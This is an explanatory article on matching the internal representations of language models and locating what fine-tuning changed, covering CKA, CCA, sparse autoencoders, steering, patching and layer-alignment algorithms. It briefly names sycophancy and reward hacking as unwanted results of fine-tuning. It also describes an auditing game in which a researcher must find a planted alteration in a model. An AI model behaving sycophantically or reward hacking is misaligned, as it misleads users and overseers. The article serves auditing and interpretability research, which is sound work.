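# Matching the internal representations of different AI models, and locating what fine-tuning changed

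## What it means to match two models and to locate a change

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Two language models may differ in size, design and training data, or one may be a copy of the other with a little more training.

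Two models' outputs are fairly easy to compare because they mean the same thing in both models. Internal representations are harder, since a number computed partway through one model may have no counterpart in the other.

Much of the practical interest is in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a tuned model, such as one that holds a conversation and refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also produce unwanted behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the intended task). An auditor who could isolate what fine-tuning changed would have much less to inspect than one who starts with the whole tuned model.

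Programmers review a new version of a program by reading the "diff", the list of lines that changed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compare "model diffing" to this practice and credit the idea to Chris Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI in 2018. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), gave an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The term can cover comparisons of any two models, but LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page also gives a narrower meaning, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

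### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer's output for a token is the activation at that layer. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of entries in the vector. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with the same width, 2,880, but different depths, 36 and 24 layers. Models from different families usually differ in both depth and width. For example, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists a Llama model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and a Gemma model with 42 layers and a width of 3,584.

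Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector but adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the perceptron of layer $k$ add. This running sum is the residual stream.

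Because the layers' outputs are summed, whatever layer 2 adds is still there at layer 5 unless a later layer cancels it. If fine-tuning changed only layer 2's weights, the activations of the base and tuned models would typically differ at layers 3, 4 and 5 as well. A difference in activations at layer 5 is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning changed layer 5's weights.

### Same behaviour, different coordinates

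An activation is a point in a space whose number of dimensions equals the model's width, and in the residual stream the choice of axes is arbitrary. For example, suppose a model of width 2 has the activation (3, 1), and the next layer computes twice the first number plus the second, which gives 7. If we rotate the space 90 degrees counterclockwise, the activation becomes (−1, 3). If we also rotate the next layer's weights the same way, from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the output is still (−1)(−1) + 3·2 = 7, even though every number in the activation and the weights has changed.

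Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that this works for an entire transformer. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that $QQ^\top = I$. Replace the activations $X$ by $XQ$, and replace each weight matrix $W_{in}$ that takes in the residual stream by $Q^\top W_{in}$. Then

$$(XQ)(Q^\top W_{in}) = XW_{in},$$

so the nonlinear step in the middle of the layer receives exactly the numbers it received before. Replacing the layer's output matrix $W_{out}$ by $W_{out}Q$ puts the result back into the rotated space. The rescaling between layers, a step named RMSNorm, causes no trouble, because it depends on a vector's length and rotation preserves length. Some models use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so does depend on the axes. Ashkboos and colleagues handle that case by folding the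 subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which yields an equivalent RMSNorm model. All layers add to the same stream, so the same rotation has to run through the starting vectors, every layer and the final output step, a point that *ARO* (2026) makes explicitly.

If one model is a rotated copy of another, a single matrix can map its activations back to the original's. Models that merely behave alike can differ in ways that no such matrix can undo. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a broad class of models that includes language models. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their final activations, provided that the vectors involved span the whole space. Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee such a map. The proof constructs pairs of models whose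 output distributions are as close as one likes, by a standard measure, but whose final activations no linear map can match. Some image classifiers trained for the paper also had quite dissimilar activations despite similarly good performance. In the paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar activations, which is mildly encouraging for large models.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two models give different outputs on the same input, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes only from the final output step.

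### The layer map and the feature map

A hypothetical six-layer model of width 8 and four-layer model of width 6 have the same ratio of depths as the two gpt-oss models. Matching the two hypothetical models means finding two different things.

The layer map lists which layers correspond. It might pair layer 1 of the deeper model with layer 1 of the shallower one, layers 2 and 3 with layer 2, layer 4 with layer 3, and layers 5 and 6 with layer 4. The feature map converts activations from one model's space to the other's. For these two models, a linear feature map is a table of 6 × 8 = 48 numbers, and each pair of matched layers generally needs its own. Going from eight numbers to six loses information, so no feature map in this direction can be perfectly reversible over the whole space.

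Finding a layer map and finding a feature map depend on each other. Fitting a feature map requires a choice of layers, and a good reason to choose a pair of layers is that a feature map between them works well. Some methods avoid this circularity by using a similarity score that ignores rotation, which can produce a layer map without fitting a feature map. Others, such as stitching, train a feature map for each candidate pair and judge the pair by how well the map works. A correct layer map may not exist, because one model may do in a single layer what the other does in two, or may not do it at all.

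### Why a base model and its tuned version are a special case

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's own weights. Depth and width normally stay the same, as they do for every pair of base and instruction-tuned models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification*. Layer 4 of the tuned model began as layer 4 of the base model, and its 17th coordinate began as the same 17th coordinate. The layer map is therefore almost known in advance, and the feature map starts as the identity. One can subtract the base model's activation from the tuned model's activation on the same token, which is undefined for the six-layer and four-layer models.

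A fine-tuned model often stays close to its base model, though how close depends on the training. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two versions of OLMo2-32B, an open model, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. CKA ignores rotation, so these scores alone don't prove that the axes stayed the same. The shared starting weights are a better reason to think they did. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms and leaves the weights close to their starting values.

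When two models have different architectures, the internal representations of both are unknown, and finding any correspondence between them is hard. The correspondence between a base model and its fine-tuned version is mostly given already, so the problem is to pick out a small but meaningful difference among activations that barely changed.

### From activations to features

Subtracting one activation from another gives thousands of unlabeled numbers. Because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, there is little reason to expect any single axis to represent a concept. Researchers mostly look for directions instead. They hypothesize that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, each representing one feature, such as "medical topic" or "French". Under the superposition hypothesis, a model uses many more of these directions than it has dimensions, so they cannot all be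 at right angles to one another and they overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact, though most tools for finding features rely on it.

The main such tool is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network, trained on a model's activations, with two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ as a sum of learned directions, weighted by the entries of $z$. In its basic form, training minimises

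$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. People, or other language models, name a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. A crosscoder does the same with one dictionary shared by several layers or models.

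The names given to latents can be misleading. Barez and colleagues explain that a latent for words that start with S may stay at zero on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. The latents depend on how the dictionary was trained as well as on the model.

A model may not use a direction that researchers find in its activations, so they have two standard ways to check. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, and measure how the output changes. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers; adding or removing that direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from another run or another model and let the rest of the calculation proceed. The change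 in some measure of the output, such as the score of the correct answer, is the estimated effect of the part replaced.

### Three senses of locating a change

Suppose fine-tuning has taught the six-layer model to decline medical questions. Locating the change could mean stating what changed, for instance that the tuned model now declines medical questions or that a latent for medical advice behaves differently. It could mean finding the layer where the change arises, say layer 4. Or it could mean showing the cause, for example by patching the tuned model's layer-4 activations into the base model and seeing that the base model starts to decline medical questions.

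Locating a change in one of these senses does not mean locating it in the others. A researcher can identify the changed behaviour by chatting with the model, without looking at its internals, or find the layer where activations differ most without knowing what the difference represents or whether it affects the model's answers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how attention patterns and activations change under fine-tuning, and separately uses a patching-based method to identify the components that matter for the output.

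Suppose, to take an example from Barez and colleagues, that a latent for "confessing previous faults" appears in a tuned model but not in its base model. This does not establish that the tuned model uses the latent to produce its answers, or that the base model lacks a direction that could steer it towards confessing.

### Four tests of reliability

The most direct way to test a method is to train a model to have a particular behaviour, creating a "model organism", and check whether the method finds it. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* already described a version of this test, called the auditing game. One researcher alters an image classifier, perhaps so that it labels pictures with both a dog and a cat as "rifle", and another has to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the errors. Planted changes may be easier to find than those ordinary training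 produces, so success on this test is weaker evidence for a method than failure is against it.

Toy models allow a stricter check because the right answer is fully known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a toy model with fixed sets of shared and exclusive factors. When the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 factors, exclusive and shared latents were separated by a gap in density, which is roughly how often latents are active. With 4,096 latents for 450 factors, the gap disappeared. Part of the gap had therefore come from training the dictionary, though it looked like a property of the models.

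A null comparison tests what a method returns when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found "significant" brain activity. The paper runs a similar test by giving 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. Simple analyses still found apparent traces of positive and negative sentiment.

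The obvious null test for model diffing is to compare two identical copies of a model, where a method should find no difference. Subtraction always passes because the difference is zero, but a method that trains a dictionary might not. A harder test is to compare a model with a rotated copy that behaves exactly like the original. Subtraction would fail this test by returning a large difference.

Most of these tools are trained with some randomness, so it matters whether their results agree across repeated training runs. Sparse autoencoders do poorly on this test. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when only the random seed changes, although broader clusters of meaning are more stable. Repeating the fine-tuning itself with a new seed is a separate check, since a finding could pass either one and fail the other. It tests whether a change comes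 from the training data or from chance in a single run.

Of these tests, only intervention, by steering or patching, tests cause directly. For a convincing result, removing the supposed cause should weaken the behaviour, inserting it should produce the behaviour, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same. The evidence can still mislead. Networks often contain redundant routes to the same output, so removing a real cause may change nothing, and a steering direction can produce the right behaviour through a route the model does not normally use.

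## Measuring how similar two layers are

To build a layer map, researchers need to score how similar two layers are before they know how to translate between them. They usually run both models on the same $n$ inputs and put the activations in two tables. Table $X$ has one row per input and one column per coordinate of the first model's layer, and table $Y$ has the same layout for the second model's layer. Each row of $X$ corresponds to the row of $Y$ for the same input, but the columns generally don't correspond.

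### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for this job, and it has become the standard choice. First subtract each column's average, so that every column sums to zero. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

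where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For layers of width 8 and 6, $Y^\top X$ is a 6 × 8 table, and each entry measures how strongly one coordinate of the second layer varies together with one coordinate of the first. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The numerator also equals $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$. The $n \times n$ table $XX^\top$ contains the dot products between the first layer's representations of the inputs, so it shows which inputs that layer represents similarly. CKA is the cosine similarity between this table and the second layer's table, $YY^\top$. If both layers put two medical questions close together and a football report far from either, the score will be high, even if the layers use different coordinates.

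Rotating a layer's activations changes none of the three norms in the formula. Multiplying the activations by a constant $c$ multiplies the top and bottom by $c^2$, so overall scale cancels. CKA therefore gives a model and a rotated copy of it a score of exactly 1. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that two layers with a score near 1 have similar geometry, but one isn't necessarily an unchanged copy of the other.

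CKA can be high even for unrelated layers. Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,000 rows (one per input) and 4,096 columns, have a CKA of about 0.80. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so in both tables any two inputs are about equally dissimilar. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and averages zero on unrelated layers.

### Canonical correlation, Procrustes distance and shared neighbours

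Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each layer so that the activations along the two directions are as correlated as possible. It repeats this with further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so applying any invertible linear map to a layer leaves its CCA score unchanged, even if the map stretches some directions far more than others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs, any measure with this property gives the same score to every layer whose activations have full rank, so it can't distinguish between them. CCA also gives a direction with almost no variation the same weight as the one with the most. Two variants are meant to fix this. SVCCA drops the directions with the least variation before applying CCA, and projection-weighted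 CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

Procrustes distance comes from rotating one layer's activations as close as possible to the other's and measuring what is left over:

$$d(X,Y)=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If both tables are first scaled to a norm of 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2. The calculation also yields the best rotation, which can serve as a feature map.

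Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only the local arrangement of inputs. For each input, it takes the $k$ closest inputs in each layer and measures how much the two lists overlap. The Jaccard version divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid, CKNNA, which computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both layers. If every pair qualifies, CKNNA equals ordinary CKA.

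### Scoring every pair of layers

Scoring every layer of a six-layer model against every layer of a four-layer model gives a 6 × 4 matrix. If the models process text in a similar order, the high scores form a diagonal band from the first layers to the last.

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether such a matrix can recover a known matching between layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts and, for each layer, found the most similar layer in another copy. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best CCA variant. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, though, so CKA's large advantage may not carry over to language models.

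The matrix often contains blocks instead of a sharp band. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports three blocks in the open language model Pythia-6.9b: the first three layers, the final layer and everything in between. Layers within a block resembled one another much more than they resembled layers outside it. Some of this is expected, because neighbouring layers share most of the same running sum in the residual stream. Inside a block, many partners score almost equally well, so picking the highest score for each layer can match layers out of order. The alignment methods in the next section prevent this by using dynamic programming over the whole matrix.

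### Effective depth

The matrix can also show whether one model reaches a given kind of representation at an earlier layer than another. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* to study Engram, a module that lets a language model look up stored vectors for short sequences of words. They hypothesized that a model without the module uses its early layers to piece together names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and that lookup would free those layers for other work.

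They compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a baseline of the same size, taking activations at the last token of named entities. Let $S_{ij}$ be the CKA score between baseline layer $i$ and Engram layer $j$, and let $I_j$ be the set of the $k=5$ baseline layers that score highest against layer $j$. The matched depth is

$$a_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}\,i}{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}}.$$

This is an average of five layer numbers, weighted by similarity. Suppose the five most similar layers are baseline layers 10 to 14, with scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.82. Then $a_j = 49.52/4.10 \approx 12.1$. In the actual experiment, layer 5 of the Engram model was closest to about layer 12 of the baseline.

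The formula is biased, as a null comparison of a model with itself would show. The five best matches for layer 1 would typically be layers 1 to 5, which puts its matched depth near 3 rather than 1. Further up, a layer may resemble later layers more than earlier ones, which can also raise the average by up to two. This bias is too small to explain a shift from 5 to 12. Cheng and colleagues also found that the Engram model's intermediate activations, when converted directly into predictions, approached its final predictions sooner.

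Smaller shifts need more supporting evidence. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to a related lookup module and found a gain of about two to three layers in the middle of the network. A modified model trained with 23 layers still beat the 24-layer baseline on average over five benchmarks, though it did worse on two of them, MMLU and PIQA. This is better evidence than the CKA shift because it tests whether the model can do without a layer.

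### Agreement between model families

Models from different companies are fairly similar by these measures. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 base language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, at that point or later. They then applied debiased CKA to these directions, using words in place of inputs. Averaged over 207 pairs of models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the models' depth. With the word labels shuffled, it was 0.002.

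The trained layers account for only part of the 0.78. The vectors that the models use to score words at the final output step reach a similarity of 0.64 on their own. When Murphy and Brostow kept those vectors but replaced the layers before them with random ones, the similarity was still 0.57. Preprocessing also affects the result. On ordinary activations, the late-layer similarity was 0.76, and clipping extreme values first raised it to 0.88.

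Murphy and Brostow also tested whether the similarity was useful for steering. They fitted a Procrustes rotation between two models on 6,000 words, used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words, and steered the second model with them. At middle depth, the side effects of this steering on other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the second model's own directions. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85. So a rotation achieves most of the correlation that a linear map can here, at least for single common words in base models.

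### What a high or low score can hide

Fine-tuning usually makes small changes, and CKA is weakest on small changes. Suppose $X$ has two uncorrelated directions, with sums of squares 100 and 1, and $Y$ keeps only the first. Then $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 = 100^2$, $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F=\sqrt{100^2+1^2}$ and $\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F=100$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100\sqrt{100^2+1^2}}\approx 0.99995.$$

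The score has barely changed even though a whole feature is gone. If the model relied on that second direction to refuse medical questions, it could stop refusing them without any visible change in the layer matrix.

Kornblith and colleagues' expansion of the formula shows why. Let $u_i^X$ be the principal components of $X$, meaning its main patterns of variation across the inputs, and $\lambda_i^X$ their sums of squares. Then

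$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

CKA weights each match by the product of two sums of squares, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance gets about a ten-thousandth of the weight. Procrustes distance gives small directions more weight than CKA does. On the same example, after scaling, it is about 0.0099 out of a possible 2. As a share of the range, that is about a hundred times CKA's drop. CCA gives small directions as much weight as large ones. If $Y$ had a second direction as small as $X$'s but carrying something unrelated, the mean squared correlation would fall to 0.5, while CKA would still be 0.9999.

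The scores above 0.98 between the base and tuned versions of OLMo2-32B therefore don't rule out a difference large enough to change behaviour. In the two-direction example, deleting a direction whose sum of squares is a fifth of the main direction's still gives a score of 0.98.

Ignoring rotation causes another problem when the two models share their axes. In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, the output stayed at 7 because the next layer's weights rotated too. If fine-tuning rotated only the activations, the output would change to 1, but CKA at the rotated layer would still be exactly 1. Klabunde and colleagues warn in their 2023 survey that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense where the axes already have fixed meanings. The axes of a base model and its tuned version are similarly fixed, because the later layers were trained on activations expressed in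 those axes.

Superposition can produce the opposite error, a low score for two layers that hold the same features. For example, two layers of width 2 might both represent French, German, medicine and law, with only one feature active at a time. The first layer puts French and German at opposite ends of one axis and medicine and law at opposite ends of the other. The second layer pairs French with medicine and German with law. In either layer, the position and sign of the nonzero coordinate identify the active feature. Yet with one input per feature, the CKA between the two layers is only 0.5. A layer wide enough to give each feature its own perpendicular direction would score about 0.82 against either. Since models of different widths probably pack their features differently, a middling score between them is hard to interpret.

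### Tests on trained models

The blind spot for small directions also appears in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured how well a simple classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the normal difference between two BERTs trained from different random seeds.

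| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so CKA detected the damage only after more than half of the usable sentiment information was gone. Projection-weighted CCA did best on this test but failed the opposite one, ignoring differences that don't matter. It scored the two layer 7s from BERTs with different seeds as less similar than layer 7 and any other layer within the same BERT.

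Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that in many cases they could easily manipulate CKA without substantially changing what the model did. Whether CKA drops or stays stable after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of whether behaviour changed.

No other measure is a safe replacement for CKA. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 measures through six tests on the last layers of language, vision and graph networks. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. One test resembles the search for a planted change. The researchers put clues that gave away the answer into the training data, made the clues more reliable for some groups of models than for others, and checked whether each measure could tell the groups apart. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38, where 1 is perfect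 separation, and three neighbour-based measures tied for the best score, 0.64. CKA could do poorly on this test and still rank first for language because that ranking is an average over tests.

The best evidence that CKA can locate fine-tuning differences comes from 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test data. On trick questions, where two sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first, some copies reached about 50% accuracy and others failed almost completely. Brown and colleagues took the ten best and the ten worst and compared their activations on ordinary data only. CKA showed no difference between the groups in early layers, but in roughly the last quarter of the network, copies from different groups were clearly less alike than copies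 from the same group. CKA therefore located the layers where the activations diverge, although Brown and colleagues already knew which models belonged to which group.

Ding and colleagues used the same 100 models, without sorting them into extremes, to measure how well each model's distance from the best one predicted its shortfall on the trick questions. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA. In a different set of BERTs, which varied in their original training seed as well as their fine-tuning seed, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25 on either of two other difficult tests.

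## Matching layers in order with dynamic time warping and sequence alignment

A monotone alignment chooses all the layer pairs together, looking for the best total score among maps that never reverse the order of layers. Picking the best partner for each layer separately can reverse the order, for example by matching layer 10 to layer 14 and layer 11 to layer 12.

There are far too many such maps to try one by one. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by building long alignments out of short ones. The best alignment of the first $i$ layers of one model with the first $j$ layers of another must extend the best alignment of slightly shorter stretches, so a computer can fill in a table one cell at a time. For models with 32 and 42 layers, the table has only 1,344 cells.

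Dynamic time warping, Needleman-Wunsch and Smith-Waterman all work this way. They differ mainly in how they treat a layer with no obvious partner. To compare them, take a three-layer model A and a four-layer model B with these similarities, which could be CKA scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

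### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping began in speech recognition (*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, 2026). Two people can say the same word at different speeds, so a vowel that fills three slices of one recording may fill five of the other. Warping handles this by letting one slice match several in the other recording.

For layers, let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of matching layer $i$ of model A to layer $j$ of model B, here 1 minus their similarity. Let $D_{ij}$ be the lowest total cost of aligning the first $i$ layers of A with the first $j$ layers of B. Then

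$$D_{ij}=\min\left(D_{i-1,\,j-1},\;D_{i-1,\,j},\;D_{i,\,j-1}\right)+c_{ij},$$

starting from $D_{11}=c_{11}$. The three options correspond to moving up one layer in both models, in A only, or in B only. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists the rules this imposes on the path: it starts at the first pair, ends at the last pair, never goes backwards and skips nothing. In the example, the totals are:

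| $D$ | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| A3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The lowest total cost is 0.7, in the bottom right corner. Tracing back from there recovers the path. The 0.7 is A3–B4's own cost of 0.1 plus the total of 0.6 at A2–B3. That 0.6 is A2–B3's own cost of 0.2 plus the total of 0.4 at A2–B2, and that 0.4 is A2–B2's own cost of 0.3 plus the 0.1 at A1–B1. So A1 matches B1, A2 matches both B2 and B3, and A3 matches B4.

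Warping assumes that every layer has a counterpart. If B2 did something that model A never does, warping would still match it to a layer in A, and the only sign of the mismatch would be a large distance between the two layers.

Many users also restrict the path to a Sakoe-Chiba band, which allows only pairs with $|i-j|\le w$. This saves a lot of computing time on long recordings but almost none on layers, where it also adds the assumption that matching layers differ in depth by at most $w$. With 32 and 42 layers, $w$ would have to be at least 10 for the path to reach the last pair.

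### Needleman-Wunsch and the cost of a gap

Biologists align DNA and protein sequences to work out how they are related by evolution, a purpose that Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2022), in *Align-RUDDER*, describe before borrowing the technique for AI agents. Mutations can insert or delete letters, so a sensible alignment has to be able to leave letters unmatched. The algorithm that Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published in 1970 allows this by means of gaps, each at a cost $g$. It maximises a score instead of minimising a cost:

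$$F(i,j)=\max\{F(i-1,j-1)+s(i,j),\;F(i-1,j)-g,\;F(i,j-1)-g\},$$

with $F(i,0)=-ig$ and $F(0,j)=-jg$. The match score $s(i,j)$ is positive for a good match and negative for a bad one. Only the first option matches two layers, so each layer gets at most one partner.

With $s$ equal to similarity minus 0.5 and $g=0.1$, the example gives:

| $F$ | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
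| A2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The best score is 1.0, which comes from matching A1 to B1 (0.4), leaving B2 unmatched (−0.1), matching A2 to B3 (0.3) and matching A3 to B4 (0.4). Matching A2 to B2 and leaving out B3 would score 0.9. B2 is left out instead of B3 only because A2's similarity is 0.7 with B2 and 0.8 with B3.

The 0.5 and the 0.1 look like two separate settings, but they act as one. If an alignment of models with $m$ and $n$ layers contains $k$ matched pairs, it leaves $m+n-2k$ layers unmatched. Its total score is therefore

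$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left(\text{similarity}-0.5+2g\right)-g(m+n).$$

The last term is the same for every alignment. With $g=0.1$, the algorithm maximises the sum, over matched pairs, of similarity minus 0.3, so it never gains by matching two layers whose similarity is below 0.3. The choice of $g$ therefore determines how similar two layers must be to count as counterparts, and the algorithm doesn't provide that threshold. Biologists had the same difficulty. Hwa and Lässig (1998), in *Optimal Detection of Sequence Similarity by Local Alignment*, report that until then researchers had mostly chosen the settings for alignment with gaps by trial and error.

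### Smith-Waterman

Two proteins may share one region and otherwise have nothing in common. Needleman-Wunsch would force an alignment of both from end to end, and the unrelated parts could swamp the related one. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman's algorithm of 1981 adds a fourth option, zero:

$$H(i,j)=\max\{0,\;H(i-1,j-1)+s(i,j),\;H(i-1,j)-g,\;H(i,j-1)-g\}.$$

The alignment restarts whenever its running score would fall below zero. The best local alignment ends at the highest value in the table and extends back to the nearest zero. Hwa and Lässig point out that removing the reset at zero turns this method back into Needleman-Wunsch.

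In the example, Needleman-Wunsch and Smith-Waterman give the same alignment when $g=0.1$. If we raise the gap penalty to 0.4, Needleman-Wunsch keeps that alignment, which now scores 0.7, but Smith-Waterman switches to one that scores 0.8, matching A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B4. It matches A1 with B2 (similarity 0.6) instead of B1 (similarity 0.9) only because it penalizes gaps in the middle but not layers left out at the ends, such as B1.

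Local alignment would suit two models that do similar work in the middle but handle their inputs or outputs differently. This is plausible for models from different families, since Murphy and Brostow found such models less alike at the first layer than at later layers.

If two models perform the same two computations in opposite orders, none of the three algorithms can match both. Some evidence suggests that this restriction is reasonable. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) let each layer spread its match over several others, and still found that early layers matched early ones and deeper layers kept their relative positions.

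### An added layer or a divided computation

Warping and Needleman-Wunsch treat B2 differently in the example. Warping matches A2 to both B2 and another layer, which is right if model B does in two layers what model A does in one. Needleman-Wunsch leaves B2 unmatched, which is right if B2 is an additional layer with no equivalent in model A.

The similarities don't show which description is true. Dynamic time warping can't leave B2 out, and Needleman-Wunsch can't match A2 twice, so each algorithm's answer follows from its rules. Someone who runs only one of them could easily mistake its assumption for a finding about the models.

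The vector each layer adds to the residual stream would be better evidence. If B2 and B3 split A2's computation, a feature map fitted between their combined additions and A2's should predict one from the other. If B2 is an additional layer, what it adds should be hard to predict from anything in A2. Scores on the activations themselves separate these cases less clearly, because each activation also contains everything that earlier layers added.

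Deleting B2 and measuring how much the model's performance drops is a weaker test. A small drop would suggest that B2 is dispensable, but a large drop could mean either that B2 performs half of A2's function or that it performs a different important function.

### Results from model merging

In practice, ordered layer maps are used mostly for model merging, which combines the weights of two trained networks into one. If the networks differ in depth, whoever merges them has to decide which layers to combine.

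Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, require every layer of the shallower network to have its own partner in the deeper one. The map must be strictly increasing, and the first and last hidden layers must match. With $C(j,i)$ as 1 minus the CKA between layer $j$ of the deeper network and layer $i$ of the shallower one, the recursion is

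$$S(i,j)=\min\{S(i,j-1),\;S(i-1,j-1)+C(j,i)\}.$$

The first option adds no cost for skipping a layer of the deeper network. A fixed gap cost would not change which map is chosen, because every permitted map skips the same number of layers. On the worked example, this method gives the same map as Needleman-Wunsch, with a cost of 0.4.

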